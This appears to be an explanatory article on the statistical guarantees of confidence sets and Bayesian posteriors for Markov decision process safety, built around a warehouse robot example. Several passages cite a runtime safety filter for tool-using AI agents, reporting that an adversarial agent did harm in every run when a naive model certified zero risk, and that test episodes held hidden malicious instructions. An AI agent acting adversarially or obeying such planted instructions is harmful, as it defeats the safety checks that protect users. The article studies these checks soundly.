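# Confidence Sets and Bayesian Posteriors over Transition Models: What Their Safety Guarantees Promise

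## Unknown transition probabilities and the probability of failure

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves between states. In each state, a decision-maker picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Given a complete model, software can compute the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities as a requirement that often cannot be met in practice. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from data, and the estimates contain errors. A claim such as "the system fails with probability at most 0.3%" therefore involves two uncertainties. The system may fail by chance even if the model is correct, and the model itself may be wrong. To handle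 the second, some statisticians construct a confidence set for the unknown model and others compute a Bayesian posterior over models.

### A robot beside a stairwell

A warehouse robot carries parcels from a dock to a shelf along a route next to an open stairwell. The model has four states: dock, edge, shelf and stairwell. At the dock the robot can drive slowly or fast. If it drives slowly, it reaches the shelf with probability 0.8 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.2. If it drives fast, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. At the edge its only action is to reverse, which returns it to the dock with probability 0.9 and tips it into the stairwell with probability 0.1. A run ends at the shelf or in the stairwell.

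"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot at the edge for the fifth time faces the same odds as it did the first time. If each drift loosened a wheel, the odds would change, and the model would need extra states to record the wheel's condition.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, for instance "always drive slowly". The safety requirement here is to reach the shelf without ever entering the stairwell, which specialists call a reach-avoid requirement. Let θ stand for the whole list of transition probabilities, and let f(θ) be the failure probability: the chance that a run of the policy breaks the requirement if θ is the true list. Write q for the chance of drifting to the edge and r for the chance of tipping over while reversing. To fail, the robot must first drift, and then either tip over or return to the dock and face the same risk again:

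f = q · (r + (1 − r) · f), so f(θ) = qr / (1 − q(1 − r)).

With q = 0.2 and r = 0.1 this gives 0.02/0.82, about 2.4%. The policy "always drive fast" fails in about 4.1% of runs.

Some applications concern the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026), for example, treats a language model that issues tool calls as the decision-maker in an MDP, where failure means triggering something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

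Even someone who knows θ exactly cannot predict whether tomorrow's run will end in the stairwell. A thousand slow runs will produce about 24 falls, though 19 or 29 would be unsurprising. Only a different policy or a different robot can lower this 2.4% probability, but more runs do reduce uncertainty about q and r. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric for the randomness that remains when θ is known, and epistemic for ignorance about θ. A single percentage does not separate them. One fall in 41 runs and 1,000 falls in 41,000 runs both give an estimate of 2.4%, but the second is much more reliable because it rests on more data.

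### From runs to counts

Now suppose that nobody knows θ, but the warehouse has a log of 410 slow runs. One run went from the dock to the edge, back to the dock, and then to the shelf. Because of the Markov property, an analyst can split this run into three separate observations: a slow departure that led to the edge, a reversal that led back to the dock, and a slow departure that led to the shelf. Splitting every run this way turns the log into a table of counts.

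| State and action | Next state | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, drive slowly | Shelf | 400 | 0.80 |
| Dock, drive slowly | Edge | 100 | 0.20 |
| Edge, reverse | Dock | 90 | 0.90 |
| Edge, reverse | Stairwell | 10 | 0.10 |

For a fixed number of visits to one state-action pair, the counts of its successors follow a multinomial distribution, like the tallies from repeated throws of a many-sided, possibly loaded die. Each pair has its own die. The probability of the log is a product of the θ values, each raised to the power of its count, and this product splits into one factor per pair. It follows that the θ values that make the log most probable are the observed shares, as the lecture notes for the University of Washington's *UW STAT 516/491* (2026) derive for Markov chains. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008)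 uses the same estimate for each state-action pair.

Putting the shares into the formula gives 2.4% again, which is also the fraction of runs that ended in the stairwell (10 of 410). The model is still useful because its parts can be reused. Reversing at the edge works the same way however the robot got there, so a log of fast runs, in which the robot reaches the edge more often, also provides evidence about r.

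The number of visits to one row of the table depends on outcomes in other rows. For example, the log contains 500 slow departures from only 410 runs because 90 reversals sent the robot back to the dock. Baheri and Wei point out that a formula for samples of fixed size therefore does not automatically apply. They choose a number of visits for each row before looking at the log, use exactly that many from the start of the log, and discard the rest. Strehl and Littman likewise ignore visits after a preset number. In a grid-world test by Baheri and Wei, a safety filter built from the truncated data had to forbid 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

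A second problem is that the states may not satisfy the Markov property, which requires the next state to depend only on the current one. Baheri and Wei reduce an agent's long transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, including whether the agent has obtained confirmation for a risky change. When they removed this fact from the state, they found with a statistical test that in 4 of 7 rows of the transition table, the next state also depended on the previous one. Counts from such a table combine transitions that have different probabilities. They add that the test can expose a bad set of states, but passing it doesn't prove that the states are Markov.

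### The worst case over a set of models

Engineers who distrust a single estimate of each transition probability can use a range instead. An uncertain MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. It is called an interval MDP if the set specifies an interval for each transition probability. The worst-case bound is the largest failure probability over all models in the set. To find it, researchers imagine an adversary, conventionally called "nature", who picks the probabilities from the set that make failure most likely.

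Say that reversing tips the robot over with a probability in [0.05, 0.20] and returns it to the dock with a probability in [0.85, 0.95]. Robust value iteration gives every state a provisional failure value, 1 for the stairwell and 0 for everything else at the start, and then repeatedly updates each state against the worst permitted probabilities. At the edge the update goes like this:

1. Give each successor its lower limit, 0.05 for the stairwell and 0.85 for the dock. That uses up 0.90, and leaves 0.10 of probability to hand out.
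2. Rank the successors by failure value. The stairwell (value 1) comes before the dock (value 0).
3. Fill the worst successor first. The stairwell could take another 0.15 before it reached its upper limit, but only 0.10 is left, so it ends at 0.15 and the dock stays at 0.85.
4. The new value of the edge is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.15.

The upper limit of 0.20 is unreachable because the dock must receive a probability of at least 0.85. Suppose a slow departure leads to the edge with probability in [0.15, 0.25] and to the shelf with probability in [0.75, 0.85]. The next update gives the dock a value of 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Later rounds raise this to 0.0455 and 0.0472, and it converges to 1/21, or about 4.8%, nearly double the estimate from the shares.

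The values approach their limit from below, so stopping too soon gives a bound that is too small. One way to prevent this is to keep a lower and an upper value for every state, as the procedure in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does.

Even narrow probability intervals can greatly change the result when a run is long. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the verification program Storm, analyses a children's board game that lasts about 21 or 22 rounds. With a fair six-sided die, the players win with probability 0.63 under the best strategy. If each face can have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the players' chance of winning becomes 0.43 when the probabilities are least favourable to them and 0.80 when they are most favourable.

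For ordinary reachability in interval MDPs, the answer is the same whether nature makes one choice for the edge and keeps it or chooses again at every visit, as Volk and colleagues note. It does matter whether the intervals are really unrelated. If heavy parcels made drifting more likely but tipping less likely, no actual parcel would combine the worst q with the worst r. The calculation above pairs them, so its bound would still be valid but looser than necessary. Modelling the link tightens the bound but can make the computation much harder. Suilen and colleagues report in their 2024 survey that, for discounted rewards, evaluating even a fixed policy becomes NP-hard, and so probably intractable for large models, once nature's choices in different states depend on one another.

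### Transitions that nobody has seen

All of this presumes a list of the possible transitions, and most methods take that list, the graph of the MDP, as known. The 2022 method of Suilen and colleagues assumes knowledge of which transitions have probability 0, which have probability 1 and which lie in between, and it keeps the lower limit of every interval above zero so that no transition can drop to probability 0. Methods assume the graph partly because the standard algorithms sort states by what they can reach before computing any numbers. Current work still makes this assumption. The algorithm in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which covers several decision-makers acting at once, needs the possible successors as an input, and its implementation sets a minimum of 0.00001 for their probabilities in one of its preparatory calculations.

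If the graph lacks a transition that exists, the worst-case bound can be too low. Suppose the warehouse puts up a guard rail, and an engineer deletes the transition from edge to stairwell. Every model in the uncertain MDP now has f(θ) = 0, so the worst-case bound is zero whatever intervals the other transitions have. If the rail in fact gives way in one reversal out of a hundred, the true failure probability is about 0.25%. The mistake may well not show up in the log, since a hundred reversals pass without a fall with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives the general bound: a transition of probability at least p goes unobserved in y samples with probability at most (1 − p)^y.

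Baheri and Wei produced a failure of this kind in a simulated file system. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took either of the two dangerous routes. A "plug-in" model, which treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities, gave the unseen hazards probability zero and certified zero risk. An adversarial agent then caused harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment. With their own filter, which assumed that an untried action could lead to any successor state on a list of candidates, the adversary caused no harm.

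For systems that run without a time limit the problem is worse, because the answer can depend on whether a tiny probability is exactly zero. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) give an example with three states. From the middle state, the process moves to the target with probability ε and otherwise stays put (here ε is a transition probability, not a bound on failure). It eventually reaches the target with probability 1 if ε is above zero, but never reaches it if ε is zero. At ε = 0.000001, an observer waiting in the middle state needs about three million steps for a 95% chance of seeing the move. Akshay and colleagues prove that, because ε can be arbitrarily small, no sample size computed from the size of the model alone is enough to certify that the process reaches its target.

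Like much earlier work, they assume a known minimum p_min for every nonzero transition probability. With p_min = 0.01, a transition that exists would go unseen through 500 visits with probability below 0.7%, so an analyst can rule out a transition that has not appeared after enough visits. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses this reasoning to reconstruct the whole graph. Akshay and colleagues call the assumption mild. That seems generous when the rare transition is the accident itself, because its probability is what the engineer wants to learn.

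Baheri and Wei do not need such a minimum, because their horizon is finite. They require a set of candidate successors for each action. The guarantee still holds if this set is too large, although in their grid world, admitting every state as a candidate roughly doubles the width of the uncertainty around each row. The guarantee fails if the set omits a real successor. Every one of these methods therefore relies on some outside knowledge. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) quotes Daca and colleagues (2017) on this point: "some information about the Markov chain is necessary for providing statistical guarantees."

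### A thousand runs without a failure

The smallest model with an unknown failure probability has one state, "ready", and one action, "run". Each run either succeeds and returns the system to "ready", or fails. The list θ contains one number, p, the chance that a run fails, so f(θ) = p. The graph includes both success and failure from the start, so no possible transition is missing. The data are 1,000 independent runs without a failure. Independence here includes the assumption that p stays constant, with no wear or change of surroundings.

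Real test records are similar, though seldom so clean. Seven controllers ran 1,050 episodes behind Baheri and Wei's filter without an unsafe outcome. But each controller ran only 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a hidden malicious instruction, so no single p describes the record.

With only two outcomes, the multinomial distribution becomes binomial. The observed share of failures is 0/1,000, so the risk under the plug-in model would again be zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of a thousand runs without a failure is (1 − p)^1000. This is about 0.004% when p is 1 in 100, 37% when p is 1 in 1,000, and 90% when p is 1 in 10,000.

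## What each probability statement says

An engineer who has watched the thousand clean runs may want to report that the system fails in at most 0.3% of runs, "with 95% confidence". Researchers write sentences like this with several different meanings. Let U(D) be the bound that a rule computes from the data D. Four statements then need separating:

1. Confidence bound: for every θ, P( f(θ) ≤ U(D) | θ ) ≥ 1 − δ.
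2. Credible bound: given this D and a prior, P( f(θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.
3. Posterior average: given this D and a prior, E[ f(θ) | D ] ≤ ε.
4. Population guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of environments, P( f(θ_new) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ν for a new environment from the same population.

| Statement | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | The data, and with them the computed bound | The true θ, which nobody knows |
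| Credible bound | θ | The data and the prior |
| Posterior average | θ and the outcome of the next run | The data and the prior |
| Population guarantee | The sampled environments and the new one | The policy and the population of environments |

The confidence bound and the credible bound are easy to confuse because their formulas differ mainly in what the probability is conditioned on. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) compute lower bounds on a policy's reward from logged data and prove one theorem for each kind of bound. In the confidence theorem, the probability is over data sets, given the true transition probabilities, while in the credible theorem it is over transition probabilities, given the data set.

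### The confidence bound

Take the failure probability p as a fixed number that nobody knows. The exact rule for an upper bound counts the failures in the log, say k, and reports the largest p under which k or fewer failures would still have a 5% chance. The clean log has k = 0, so the rule solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 and reports

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.299%.

One failure would have raised the bound to 0.47%. The bound falls below the true p only if the log contains so few failures that, under the true p, the chance of seeing that many or fewer was below 5%. This holds whatever p is, so the coverage is at least 95% for every system. It is 100% for systems whose true p is below 0.299%, because the rule never reports a smaller bound.

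The deployer may conclude that the rule that produced the 0.299% bound errs in at most 5% of repeated tests, whatever the system. This does not mean that p lies below 0.299% with probability 95%, because p is not random here and this particular bound is either right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call the repeated-test interpretation "rather contrived" because it refers to a set of experiments that nobody carried out. That complaint is fair for someone with one system and one log, but a test laboratory that applies the rule to hundreds of products comes close to carrying out those experiments, and it needs no prior for any of the products.

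### The posterior and its average

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, and the uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the clean log, (1 − p)^1000, and rescales the product to integrate to 1, which gives the posterior density 1001 · (1 − p)^1000. The posterior probability that p exceeds some value x is then (1 − x)^1001. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a credible bound of 0.2988%, slightly below the confidence bound of 0.2991%. The bounds differ because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean run.

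The deployer can now say that, given the log and the prior, p lies below 0.299% with probability 95%. A different prior would give a different number from the same log. Littlewood and Strigini expect the two schools to agree to within an order of magnitude unless the Bayesian's prior is extremely strong. The results match much more closely here because the prior is uniform and the model has only one unknown.

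The posterior average of p is

∫ p · 1001 · (1 − p)^1000 dp = 1/1002 ≈ 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance of another success after n successes in n trials, starting from ignorance. They apply the result to software development methods. By this formula, a method that had produced ten ultra-reliable programs in ten attempts would still have a 1-in-12 chance of failing on the eleventh.

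For the deployer, 1/1002 is the probability that run 1,001 fails, and she can multiply it by the cost of a failure to get the run's expected cost. This probability is a third of the credible bound because it is the posterior mean, while the bound is the 95th percentile.

In risk analysis, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes these two levels by reserving "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. A person asked how likely heads is on the next toss of a coin answers with one number. If the question is what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, the answer is a curve that assigns a probability to each possible share. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency". In their terms, the engineer is 95% confident that the frequency of failure is no larger than 0.299%.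 They use "confident" for a Bayesian credible bound, so the word alone does not tell a reader whether a report is Bayesian or frequentist.

The mean of the curve gives the probability for the next toss, but as Kaplan and Garrick point out, nobody can recover the curve from its mean. Suppose one engineer is certain that p is 0.1%, while another gives 99% probability to p = 0 and 1% to p = 10%. Both have a posterior mean of 0.1%, so they agree about the next run but not about the next thousand. The first engineer gives a 37% probability that all thousand pass. The second gives 99%, and expects around a hundred failures in the remaining 1% of cases.

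Without the full posterior, an average failure probability and a credible bound constrain each other only loosely. From an average of 1/1002 alone, Markov's inequality gives a 95% credible bound of about 2%, nearly seven times the bound from the full posterior. Conversely, a 95% credible bound of 0.299% is compatible with an average as high as 5.3%, if the remaining 5% of the posterior is on systems that always fail. A thousand clean runs rule that out in the running example, but with a complicated model and a short log, the deployer should ask for both numbers.

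### The next thousand runs

Deployment usually means many runs. If p is 0.299%, another thousand runs all succeed with probability 5%, by the same equation that produced the bound. So the confidence bound guarantees only that the chance of another clean thousand is at least about 5%. A Bayesian averages that chance over the posterior instead:

∫ (1 − p)^1000 · 1001 · (1 − p)^1000 dp = 1001/2001 ≈ 50%.

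The two figures are consistent because the 5% applies to a system at the limit of what the bound allows, while the 50% is an average that gives most of its weight to better systems.

If the engineer treats 1/1002 as the true failure probability p and raises 1 − 1/1002 to the power 1,000, she gets a third figure, a 37% chance that all 1,000 runs succeed. The result of this common shortcut is too low because it treats p as known. All 1,000 runs share the same unknown p, so a very small p makes every run safer, while a large p tends to cause several failures in the same series. The posterior average gives the correct risk for one run, but the risk for a series depends on the whole posterior.

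Littlewood and Strigini derive the near-even odds for software that runs continuously. They assume a constant failure rate λ per hour, a flat prior over λ and t₀ hours of testing without a failure. The posterior density is then t₀ · exp(−λt₀), and the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). At t = t₀ this probability is one half. They use the result to show how little one can establish by testing.

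Civil aviation requires fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours for some equipment. This requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to the same paper. An observer with no prior belief must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free, which would take more than 100,000 years on a single machine.

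A strong prior can solve this problem, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong it must be. If the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, one prior that just suffices gives a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins. A thousand hours without failure then raise that chance to 50%. Almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior, and somebody would have to justify that prior by other means.

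They admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. They chose it partly because, when the log contains no failures, a more common prior for expressing total ignorance gives a posterior that has infinite total mass and cannot be used for prediction. A different prior would change the numbers, but only one that already favours extreme reliability could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that many readers had taken fixed numerical limits from their paper of two decades earlier. They had meant each claim to be paired with a confidence level. In the running example, the same thousand runs support a bound of 0.299% at 95% confidence, 0.46% at 99% and 0.1% at 63%. To claim 0.1% at 95%, the engineer needs 2,995 clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini cite a proposed British reactor whose protection system may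 fail on at most one demand in a billion. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion clean demands.

### How coverage and posterior probability are related

One identity connects coverage, which concerns repeated data sets, with posterior probability, which concerns the data set in hand. Imagine a factory that draws the θ of each new system from the prior π(θ), after which a test of the system produces a data set D. The probability of a particular pair can be written in two ways:

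π(θ) · P(D | θ) = P(D) · P(θ | D).

Now add up the probability of all the pairs in which the computed bound is true. Going through the data sets for one θ at a time gives the coverage at that θ, weighted by the prior. Going through the models for one data set at a time gives the posterior probability that the bound is true, weighted by how often that data set occurs. Both routes add up the same pairs, so

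Σ_θ π(θ) · P(bound true | θ) = Σ_D P(D) · P(bound true | D).

(With a continuous θ, an integral replaces the sum.) The coverage averaged over the prior equals the posterior probability averaged over data sets.

The averages agree, but the individual terms can differ a great deal. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 systems. Of these, 100 are sound, with a failure probability of 0.01%, and 9,900 are faulty, with a failure probability of 0.4%. An engineer tests each one for 1,000 runs and applies the exact 95% rule. The expected counts are:

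| | No failures (bound 0.299%) | One or more failures (bound 0.47% or higher) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, p = 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Faulty, p = 0.4% | 180 | 9,720 | 9,900 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

The bound is false only for the 180 faulty systems that passed without a failure, so it is true for 9,820 of the 10,000 systems. The rows show coverage of 100% for sound systems and 98.2% for faulty ones, so the rule meets its guarantee for both. The columns show that the bound is true for all 9,730 systems that failed at least once, but for only 90 of the 270 with a clean log.

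Among tests with clean logs, the bound is right one time in three. A deployer who knew the make-up of the factory's output could compute that figure, and her 95% credible bound would be 0.4%. The confidence bound still meets its guarantee, which limits the share of errors across all 10,000 tests, but those errors are concentrated in the logs that look best. If she knows nothing about the factory, she can't compute the one-in-three figure, and a defender of confidence bounds would say that the uniform prior only appears to supply the missing information.

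The credible bound's coverage can also fall below 95% for individual systems. Under the uniform prior, its posterior probability is exactly 95% for every possible log, so by the identity its average coverage is also exactly 95%. Its coverage is 100% for every p below 0.2988% and dips just under 95% immediately above that value. For a system that fails every time, coverage is zero, because 1,000 failures in 1,000 runs produce a bound of 99.995%, below the true failure rate of 100%. This lapse is harmless because nobody would deploy that system, but with other priors coverage can fall short at failure rates that matter.

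A simulation by Petrik and Russell agrees with the identity. For one state with five possible successors, they drew the true transition probabilities from the prior and simulated 200 data sets of each size. One of their methods sets its reward bound at the 5% point of the posterior, and it violated the safety requirement in about 5% of the trials. Another method uses a credible region for all five probabilities together, which is stricter than a bound on one reward requires, and it had no violations. The identity holds mathematically for any prior, but it describes the error rate on real systems only if those systems come from the prior that the engineer used.

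### New environments

Confidence bounds and credible bounds both concern the system the engineer tested. A company installing its robot in warehouses it has never visited needs a statement about warehouses in general. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, provide one for settings where hidden conditions, such as the wind around a drone, change the transition probabilities. They define the violation risk as the probability that the stated performance bound fails in an environment drawn from the population, and they compute an upper limit on this risk that holds with a chosen confidence.

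In their drone example, with 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of wind conditions leave the drone with less than a 71.0% chance of reaching its target without a collision. The 99% refers to the sample of conditions used in the calculation, and the 2.7% refers to the weather on some future day. In their simulations, the actual share of conditions below the 71.0% threshold was about 0.3%.

The running example supports almost no claim of this kind, because all 1,000 runs took place in one environment. Even if the engineer could measure f(θ) exactly at each site, she would need 59 randomly chosen sites that all meet the bound to support ν = 5% at 95% confidence. If more than 5% of all sites violated the bound, the chance of this result would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A single good site supports only ν = 95% at the same confidence, however many runs she does there.

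A deployer may apply the guarantee to a new site only if the site comes from the same population as the sample, and even then she cannot claim anything about that site in particular. If a new warehouse has an unusually slippery floor, the guarantee still holds for the population but is a poor guide to that warehouse.

### Three sources of confidence

A reported "95% confidence" can refer to randomness in the real-world data, in the choice of environments, or in a computer's random draws. A reader can tell which one applies by asking what someone would have to repeat to see the 5% of errors. It is the test of the system in the first case, the choice of environments in the second, and only the calculation in the third.

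Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, design controllers for systems such as a drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They assign no probabilities to the mass and guard against every value in the range. For random disturbances such as wind, they use samples and prove a PAC guarantee that, with a chosen confidence over those samples, the drone reaches its goal safely with at least the computed probability. The meaning of that confidence depends on where the samples came from. If they were wind measurements, it would account for the chance that the measurements were unrepresentative. In the drone experiment, the samples were 20,000 draws from a Gaussian distribution that Badings and colleagues had specified themselves, so the confidence accounts only for unrepresentative draws and not for the possibility that real gusts aren't Gaussian.

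The same caution applies to the method of Schnitzer and colleagues. In the field, its results would depend on chance in both the choice of environments and the runs recorded in each one. They account for both, allowing an error probability of 0.0001 per environment for the runs and 0.01 for the final guarantee. In their benchmarks, software generates both the environments and the runs.

Bayesian calculations usually involve computer draws as well. When the posterior has no convenient formula, an analyst samples models from it and takes the 95th percentile of their failure probabilities. Petrik and Russell use 1,000 draws for each state and action, and their proofs assume that sampling error is negligible. In the running example, 1,000 posterior draws would give a credible bound that scatters around 0.299% with a standard deviation of about 0.014 percentage points. With 100,000 draws, the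 standard deviation would be a tenth of that. More draws don't change the central value of 0.299%, because it depends on the thousand real runs and the prior.

Badings and colleagues note that the number of computer-drawn samples they need grows only with the logarithm of the confidence level, so a little more computing makes the error probability tiny. Real runs are slower and cost more, so engineers are tempted to replace them with simulated ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests on emulators feasible. Doubt then remains about whether the emulator behaves like the real system and whether the program that marks each run as a success or a failure can recognise a failure.

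## The case for confidence sets

Suppose an inspector must decide whether to approve the warehouse robot. The manufacturer thinks the robot is excellent, and the inspector has no opinion. With a confidence set, they don't have to resolve this difference. The manufacturer hands over the log, the list of possible transitions and the rule that turned the counts into a bound, and the inspector repeats the calculation. The manufacturer's optimism can't lower the bound. If the rule has 95% coverage, it has that coverage for every transition model the list allows, including models the manufacturer considers implausible.

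People who prefer confidence sets usually say they do so because they have no prior. In *What Are the Odds?*, a paper on estimating transition probabilities from simulations, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid Bayesian intervals because these need a prior "which we cannot justify in a grey-box setting for general Markov systems". (In a grey-box setting, the analyst knows the graph but not the probabilities.) They do not object to Bayesian methods when the prior is known.

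The guarantee must hold for every transition model, and several popular intervals don't meet that requirement. The textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, shrinks to the single point zero after a thousand clean runs. If p is 1 in 1,000, clean logs turn up 37% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval is wrong at least 37% of the time. Such methods reach 95% only on average over all values of p, and weighting every p equally in that average amounts to using a uniform prior. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the programs that estimate probabilities by simulating a model many times, and found that many use methods of this type and so have higher error rates than advertised.

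The inspector must still accept that the states satisfy the Markov property, that the graph is complete and that the log is genuine. But those are claims about the robot and its records, and she can dispute each one separately.

### From counts to a certificate

Here is the whole procedure for the robot that drives slowly, with a total error δ of 5%.

1. Count. Of 500 slow departures, 100 led to the edge, and of 100 reversals, 10 ended in the stairwell. (Take 500 and 100 as numbers of visits fixed in advance.)
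2. Split the error budget. The model has two unknown numbers, q for drifting and r for tipping over, and each gets 2.5%.
3. Compute a limit for each. A larger q or r always makes a fall more likely, so upper limits are enough. The exact binomial rule gives 23.8% for q and 17.6% for r.
4. Run worst-case value iteration over all models within the limits. The largest failure probability is 5.2%, against an estimate of 2.4%.
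5. Issue the certificate: the robot falls in at most 5.2% of runs, according to a rule that errs in at most 5% of repeated logs.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the general version, in which every combination of state, action and next state gets a two-sided interval and an equal share of δ. A state-action pair that nobody has tried gets the interval from 0 to 1.

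The proof that the certificate inherits the confidence level is short. Let C be the set of models that lie inside all m intervals, each of which misses with probability at most δ/m. Then, for any true θ:

P( θ not in C | θ ) ≤ Σ P( interval i misses | θ ) ≤ m · δ/m = δ.

If θ is in C, then f(θ) cannot exceed the largest failure probability in C, which is the reported bound U(D). Hence

P( f(θ) ≤ U(D) | θ ) ≥ P( θ in C | θ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

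The first line is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their chances. It doesn't require the intervals to be independent or assume anything about which θ are likely. The first line also doesn't depend on the requirement, so the same set C supports a certificate for a different requirement on the same robot, such as one about falls within the first ten moves.

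The proof is conservative, because the bound can hold even when some interval misses its true value. In the example, ten of the 410 runs ended in the stairwell, and applying the exact rule directly to all 410 runs gives a bound of 4.1% at the same confidence. The model-based bound is looser because it allows for bad luck in estimating both q and r at once, but the same counts can be reused for other policies.

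### Four ways to build the set

For one transition, let n be the number of visits, k the number of times the transition occurred, p̂ = k/n, and δ′ the error allowed on its interval. Meggendorfer and colleagues compare three intervals.

Hoeffding's inequality gives p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ′) / 2n ).

The Clopper-Pearson interval applies the exact rule from both sides, with an error probability of δ′/2 on each. The interval runs from B(δ′/2; k, n − k + 1) to B(1 − δ′/2; k + 1, n − k), where B(x; a, b) is the x-quantile of a Beta(a, b) distribution. The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = n.

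The Wilson interval with continuity correction starts from the bell-curve approximation and widens it. With z for the 1 − δ′/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, its limits are

( 2np̂ + z² ± ( 1 + z · √( z² − 1/n + 4np̂(1 − p̂) ± (2 − 4p̂) ) ) ) / ( 2(n + z²) ),

with plus signs for the upper limit and minus signs for the lower one.

| Method | Upper limit after 0 failures in 1,000 (one-sided error 0.01) | Half-width after 500 in 1,000 (two-sided error 0.01) |
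|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Wilson, corrected | 0.0063 | 0.041 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0046 | 0.041 |

The first column matters more for a safety claim, and Hoeffding's limit there is ten times as large as the exact bound's. Hoeffding's width doesn't depend on p̂, so even when the log contains no failures, it allows for as much scatter as a fair coin, the most variable case. An engineer would need about 109,000 clean runs to bring Hoeffding's limit down to 0.0046, which the exact bound reaches with 1,000.

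Of the other two intervals, Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice, and Budde and colleagues recommend it. *What Are the Odds?* includes a theorem that the corrected Wilson interval reaches the required coverage for every p. Budde and colleagues, three of whom also wrote that paper, later listed the interval among the unsound methods because its coverage falls short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Both conditions are normal in safety work. Suppose a transition has a true probability of 1 in 100,000 and the error allowance is 0.0007%. In about 1% of logs with 1,000 visits, the transition occurs at least once. The lower Wilson limit is then at least 0.0000118, which is above the true probability, so the interval misses more than a thousand times as often as allowed. The miss is tiny, and it makes the system look safer than it is only if the rare transition leads somewhere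 safe. Still, there is little reason to accept it when Clopper-Pearson avoids it without any added drawback.

The fourth construction covers a whole row of the transition table at once. Weissman's inequality yields the set of all distributions whose absolute differences from the observed shares add up to at most

√( 2 · ln( (2^b − 2)/δ′ ) / n ),

where b is the number of successors. Researchers call this an L1 ball. With two successors it coincides with Hoeffding's interval, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out. With more, the answer depends on where the danger lies. Take ten successors, 1,000 visits and an error of 0.01 for the row. The L1 ball lets nature move a total of 0.076 of probability towards bad successors. Ten separate Hoeffding intervals let nature add only 0.062 to any one successor, but if five of the ten are equally bad, nature can add that much to each and move 0.31 in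 total. So the ball is better when danger is spread out and worse when one successor is the stairwell. It also inherits Hoeffding's weakness for rare events.

### What it costs to split the budget

A realistic model has more than two unknowns. With 1,450 transitions and a total error of 0.01, each interval may miss the true probability with probability 0.0000069. The two-sided Hoeffding half-width at 1,000 samples grows from 0.051 to 0.079. An error allowance 1,450 times smaller widens the interval by only about half, because the width depends on the allowance through the square root of a logarithm. For a transition that never occurred, the exact upper limit grows faster, from 0.0053 to 0.0125, because it depends on the logarithm without the square root. In both cases, the engineer needs about 2.4 times as many visits to restore the original interval width.

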